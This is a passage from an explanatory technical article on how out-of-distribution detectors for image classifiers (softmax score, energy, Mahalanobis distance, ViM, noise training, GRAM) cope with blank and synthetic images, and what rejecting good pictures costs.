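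Raising T above 1 lowers the top scores of good pictures too, so the threshold drops as well. With two classes, the pictures stay in the same order, so the detector makes the same decisions. With three, the order can change. Suppose picture A's top logit leads the other two by 1 and 10, while picture B's leads both by 2. At T = 1, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.79. At T = 10, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.38, so the detector now rates B as less familiar than A.

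Temperature scaling alone seems to help only a little. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on classifiers of food images taken by an industrial sorting machine. On synthetic images, temperature scaling lowered the average false positive rate only from 62.4% to 58.5%. ODIN, which also changes each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence before scoring it, had a rate of 29.0%.

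Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and two other scores keep it. One is the highest logit itself, and the other, called energy, is

energy score = log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax scores as logits of −98, −99 and −100, but the first set has an energy score of 2.4 and the second has −97.6. A detector based on energy scores would therefore flag a blank image if the network gave it low logits for every class.

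Results on photographs are mixed. Older test sets were full of ImageNet objects, which made detectors look worse than they were, so Bitterwolf and colleagues collected 5,879 photographs and checked by eye that none contained any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On these photographs, the energy score lowered one vision transformer's false positive rate from 51.9% to 36.9%, but it raised the rate from 64.7% to 89.1% for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained only on those classes.

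### Distances between features

Other detectors look at the network's features, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the logits. The idea is that familiar pictures have features close to those of the training photographs. The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture is from each class's average after allowing for how much the features normally vary:

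distance² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the picture's features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula becomes a sum of squares, where each term is a feature's difference from the average divided by that feature's typical variation, then squared. The detector rejects the picture if the distance to the nearest class is too large. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the average of all training photographs.

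Two more methods ignore the length of the feature vector and use only its direction. The cosine method measures the angle between the picture's features and each class average. The nearest-neighbour method scales all feature vectors to the same length and measures the distance from the picture's vector to that of, for example, the 1,000th closest training photograph.

All these methods need access to the network's internal values, so a customer of a hosted labelling service would have to build a detector from only the scores it returns.

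### A class for "none of these"

A developer can also add an extra class to the classifier and train it on unsuitable pictures. How well this works depends on the pictures used, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found when they added a class for fooling images. A developer who expects blank images should therefore include some in the training set.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) adds a "none" class without needing examples of it. It finds the directions in which the features of training photographs vary most and measures how much of a new picture's feature vector lies outside them. It multiplies the length of this remainder by a constant and uses the result as the logit for the "none" class. If the softmax score of that class is high enough, the detector rejects the picture. This works only if unfamiliar pictures have a large remainder, and the remainder of a blank image might be small.

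### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues tried to correct the network itself. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), trains the network on noise as well as photographs and penalises it for being confident about the noise. The training procedure minimises

average of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average of [max_k log p_k(Z)]

The first term is the usual loss, where p_y(x) is the score for the correct class of photograph x. The second term is the log of the highest class score for a noise picture Z. With ten classes, it is 0 when the network is certain and log 0.1 (about −2.3) when every class scores 0.1, so minimising it pushes the scores towards an even spread. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise pictures.

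A network trained in this way can still be confident about pictures that differ slightly from the noise. The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore looks for the worst case near each noise picture:

average of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average of [max over u near Z of max_k log p_k(u)]

"Near" means that no colour value in u differs from the corresponding value in Z by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The software changes each noise picture in 40 small steps to raise the network's confidence, then trains the network on the result. The table gives the average top scores for networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

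| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA and ACET both removed the network's confidence in ordinary noise, reducing the false positive rate on it from 81.8% to 0%. Only ACET still worked when the researchers altered the noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs hardly changed. The error rate was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. But neither method helped with photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training photographs much more than noise does.

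Neither these tests nor the training included plain images. Hein and colleagues stretched the contrast of each noise picture until its values ran from 0 to 1. Any plain shade of grey, including black and white, differs from one of those two extremes by at least 0.5, which puts it outside the range that ACET searches. The low confidence might still carry over to plain images. In the earlier test with brightened noise, which produced nearly white pictures, ACET training cut the share that got more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network. For the network trained on house numbers, the share fell only to 50.2%. Adding plain images to the training noise would be an easy way to cover them.

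### Inputs very far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network assigns almost full confidence to some class if its input is scaled up far enough, so several of these methods cannot be a complete cure. A threshold on the highest softmax score cannot catch such inputs, and neither can temperature scaling, because a larger input makes up for any fixed T. Adding a "none" class adds one more logit, but that logit is not guaranteed to grow fastest. Training on noise changes the network's weights, but the theorem still applies. ACET raised the typical scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

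The theorem does not rule out detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance. When an input grows without limit, its features normally grow too and move away from every class average, so the detector rejects the image. This helps little with blank images, because pixel values are limited and a black image may produce unusually small features.

### Seventeen synthetic tests

The most direct evidence on blank images comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who created 17 sets of 400 synthetic images each:

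- four sets of plain images: black, white, random shades of grey, and random single colours
- four sets of coloured stripes
- four kinds of static, including photographs with their pixels shuffled
- five kinds of blurred noise or blobs

The test images have the same sizes and file formats as real ImageNet pictures. Under the suggested rule, a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 40 of the 400 images, a false positive rate above 10%. A good detector should fail no tests. The evaluation combined 11 detection methods with 26 ImageNet classifiers.

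The table shows results for two of the networks, the vision transformer ViT-B and the convolutional ConvNeXt-B. Both were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. All percentages are false positive rates.

| Network and method | Unfamiliar photographs | Black | White | Random grey | Random colour | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, highest softmax score | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
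| ViT-B, ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 2 |
| ViT-B, Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| ViT-B, cosine | 46.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, highest softmax score | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, cosine | 44.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

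With ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis detector accepted only 11 of the 400 blank images in random colours, but it accepted every black, white and grey one. A developer who tested it only on random colours would conclude that it reliably rejects blank images, and would miss its failure on black, the colour most likely to come from a covered lens or a broken camera.

The results for black and white images are all 0% or 100% because every black file reaches the network as one identical grid, and every white file as another. The test is still useful because the same thing happens with real black files, but a result of 100% reflects the same mistake on the same input, counted 400 times.

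Of the four methods, ViM had the lowest false positive rate on unfamiliar photographs with ConvNeXt-B, but it accepted every black, white and grey image. On a version of ConvNeXt-B without the pretraining, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance each failed 16 of the 17 tests. Across all 26 networks, ViM and the two Mahalanobis methods each failed more than one test on at least 21, while the cosine method did so on only 7.

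Pretraining generally helped, but the combination of network and method mattered more. On BiT, a pretrained relative of ResNet, the detector using Mahalanobis distance passed all 17 tests, while the one using the highest softmax score failed 11. It accepted about half of the images in several kinds of static, and 13.5% of the images of a single random colour.

The highest softmax score nevertheless passed the black, white and grey tests on all 14 pretrained networks. A detector passes the black test, for example, if a black image scores lower than 95% of real photographs. Large ImageNet classifiers therefore seem fairly unsure about these images, as one would expect if they fall back on a guess. The labels can still be harmful. With a threshold of 0.38, the detector would reject a black image that scored 0.3 for "microwave oven", but an application without a detector would show that label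 to the user.

### Why black can look familiar

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced the failures of the Mahalanobis distance to the length of the feature vector. The method assumes that features vary in the same way in every class. They found that in many networks the lengths differ widely within and between classes. An image with little variation in colour often activates the network weakly, so its feature vector is short, and short vectors tend to get low distances whatever the image shows.

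For example, suppose a network has two features, and a class has average features of (10, 2) that typically vary by 5 and 1. A good photograph with features of (25, 4) has a squared distance of (15/5)² + (2/1)² = 13. A blank image with features of (1, 1) has a squared distance of (9/5)² + (1/1)² = 4.24, so the detector would rate it as more familiar than the photograph.

The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length, leaving only its direction, before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance. In the example, the photograph's features point about 2 degrees away from the class average and the blank image's features point about 34 degrees away, so the two are easy to separate.

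Müller and Hein repeated the 17 tests on three networks. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 5 tests on ConvNeXtV2, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a transformer pretrained with captions. The corrected distance passed every test on all three. On real photographs, the correction lowered the average false positive rate across 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%. It removes the long feature vectors that make extremely distant inputs stand out, but no ordinary image file can contain such an input.

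Weak activation is a better explanation for why black images pass than for why plain images in random colours don't. The Mahalanobis detector on ConvNeXt-B usually rejected plain orange images but always accepted plain grey ones, even though both are uniform. Strong colours may activate filters that neutral shades do not, but neither group reports testing this.

Detectors that use only the direction of the features can also fail. In the 2023 tests, the nearest-neighbour method, which also discards the length, failed 15 of the 17 tests on a DeiT3 transformer that had no pretraining. It accepted every black image, so the features of a black image can evidently point in a familiar direction.

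### Results on other kinds of classifier

The methods ranked differently when Krumpl and colleagues used networks trained on food images. Their 25 types of synthetic image, which include black images and white images, imitate camera failures, damaged data and transmission errors. On average, the highest softmax score accepted 62.4% of these images, the Mahalanobis distance 23.7%, and GRAM, the best method, 0.44%. GRAM checks which filters in the middle of the network respond together, instead of using only the final features.

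The researchers attribute the success of feature-based methods to the training pictures, which all show one small object on the same blue background. The features of such pictures vary less, and more regularly, than those of ImageNet photographs. The averages also cover harder images, such as photographs with their colour channels swapped, so they don't show how each method would do on black images alone. But they are a good reason not to assume that the softmax score will reject blank images on every classifier just because it did on ImageNet networks.

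Another group of detectors trains a separate model to estimate how probable a picture is. These models tend to rate simple pictures as probable, so they can miss blank ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that two methods meant to correct this, Typicality and DoSE, are still affected by a picture's complexity. Its own method converts a picture into numbers that should look like random noise if the picture is familiar, and tests whether they do. Among many kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 photographs, the method was worst at detecting fog and reduced contrast, the two that bring a picture closest to a plain colour.

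### What it costs to refuse good pictures

Suppose a service receives a million pictures, of which 100 are blank and the rest are good. A detector set to accept 95% of good pictures refuses the other 5%, or about 50,000. Even if it also refuses every blank picture, only about one in 500 refusals is correct.

A direct test for uniform colour would catch the same 100 pictures, if they are perfectly uniform, and would reject almost no real photographs. Loosening the test to catch dusty or unevenly lit scans would make it reject some good pictures, but only a very loose test would reject 50,000.

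The 95% setting is a convention for comparing methods, and a developer can choose another. Krumpl and colleagues write that rejecting 5% of good data is typically unacceptable in real applications, and they recommend measuring at 99% as well. At 99%, the service would refuse about 10,000 good pictures, which is still 100 for every blank one. The detectors also miss more unfamiliar images at this setting. On the synthetic images, GRAM's false positive rate rose from 0.44% to 2.40%, and the rate for the highest softmax score rose from 62.4% to 79.7%.

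The detector would have to accept 99.99% of good images to reject no more good images than blank ones. Setting a threshold for that rate takes a lot of data, because in a sample of 10,000 good images it would depend on the single lowest score.

Detectors also wrongly reject images from some classes more often than from others. When Müller and Hein applied the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to SwinV2, the ImageNet photographs it wrongly rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. Their correction raised this to 728, spreading the errors more evenly. A customer whose pictures mostly belong to the affected classes would have far more than 5% of them rejected.

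### Static and irrelevant photographs

Defenders of learned detectors can fairly object that the calculation treats blank images as the only problem. Compressed file size can expose pure static, but no simple pixel measurement can show that a sharp photograph is irrelevant to the classifier's task.

Detectors can reject both static and unfamiliar pictures if the method suits the network. In tests on BiT by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance accepted none of the static, while one using the highest softmax score accepted between 48% and 81%, depending on the kind of static. On the food classifiers, GRAM accepted practically none of about 100,000 pictures from four public collections of photographs and textures, while a detector using the highest softmax score accepted 57.2% of them.

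Objects that resemble the real classes are much harder to reject. On an almond classifier, GRAM accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, although people can easily tell both from almonds. The best combination in the ImageNet tests, ViT-B with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 84% of doughnuts, which it often confused with bagels.

Suppose 20,000 of the million pictures are irrelevant photographs and the detector accepts 27.5% of them, the average for that combination. It rejects the other 14,500, along with 49,000 good pictures, so more than three in four rejections are still wrong. That might be acceptable if a person reviews the rejected pictures, or if a wrong label could do serious harm. If a developer knows which kinds of unsuitable pictures to expect, a filter trained on examples may be more efficient. The chest X-ray filter in the Vietnamese hospital made far fewer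 errors, though it had a narrower task.

If the uniform-colour test ran first, the detector would receive only pictures that contain some detail. The developer could then set the detector's threshold based on how common irrelevant photographs and static are, without having to reject thousands of good pictures to catch a few black ones.
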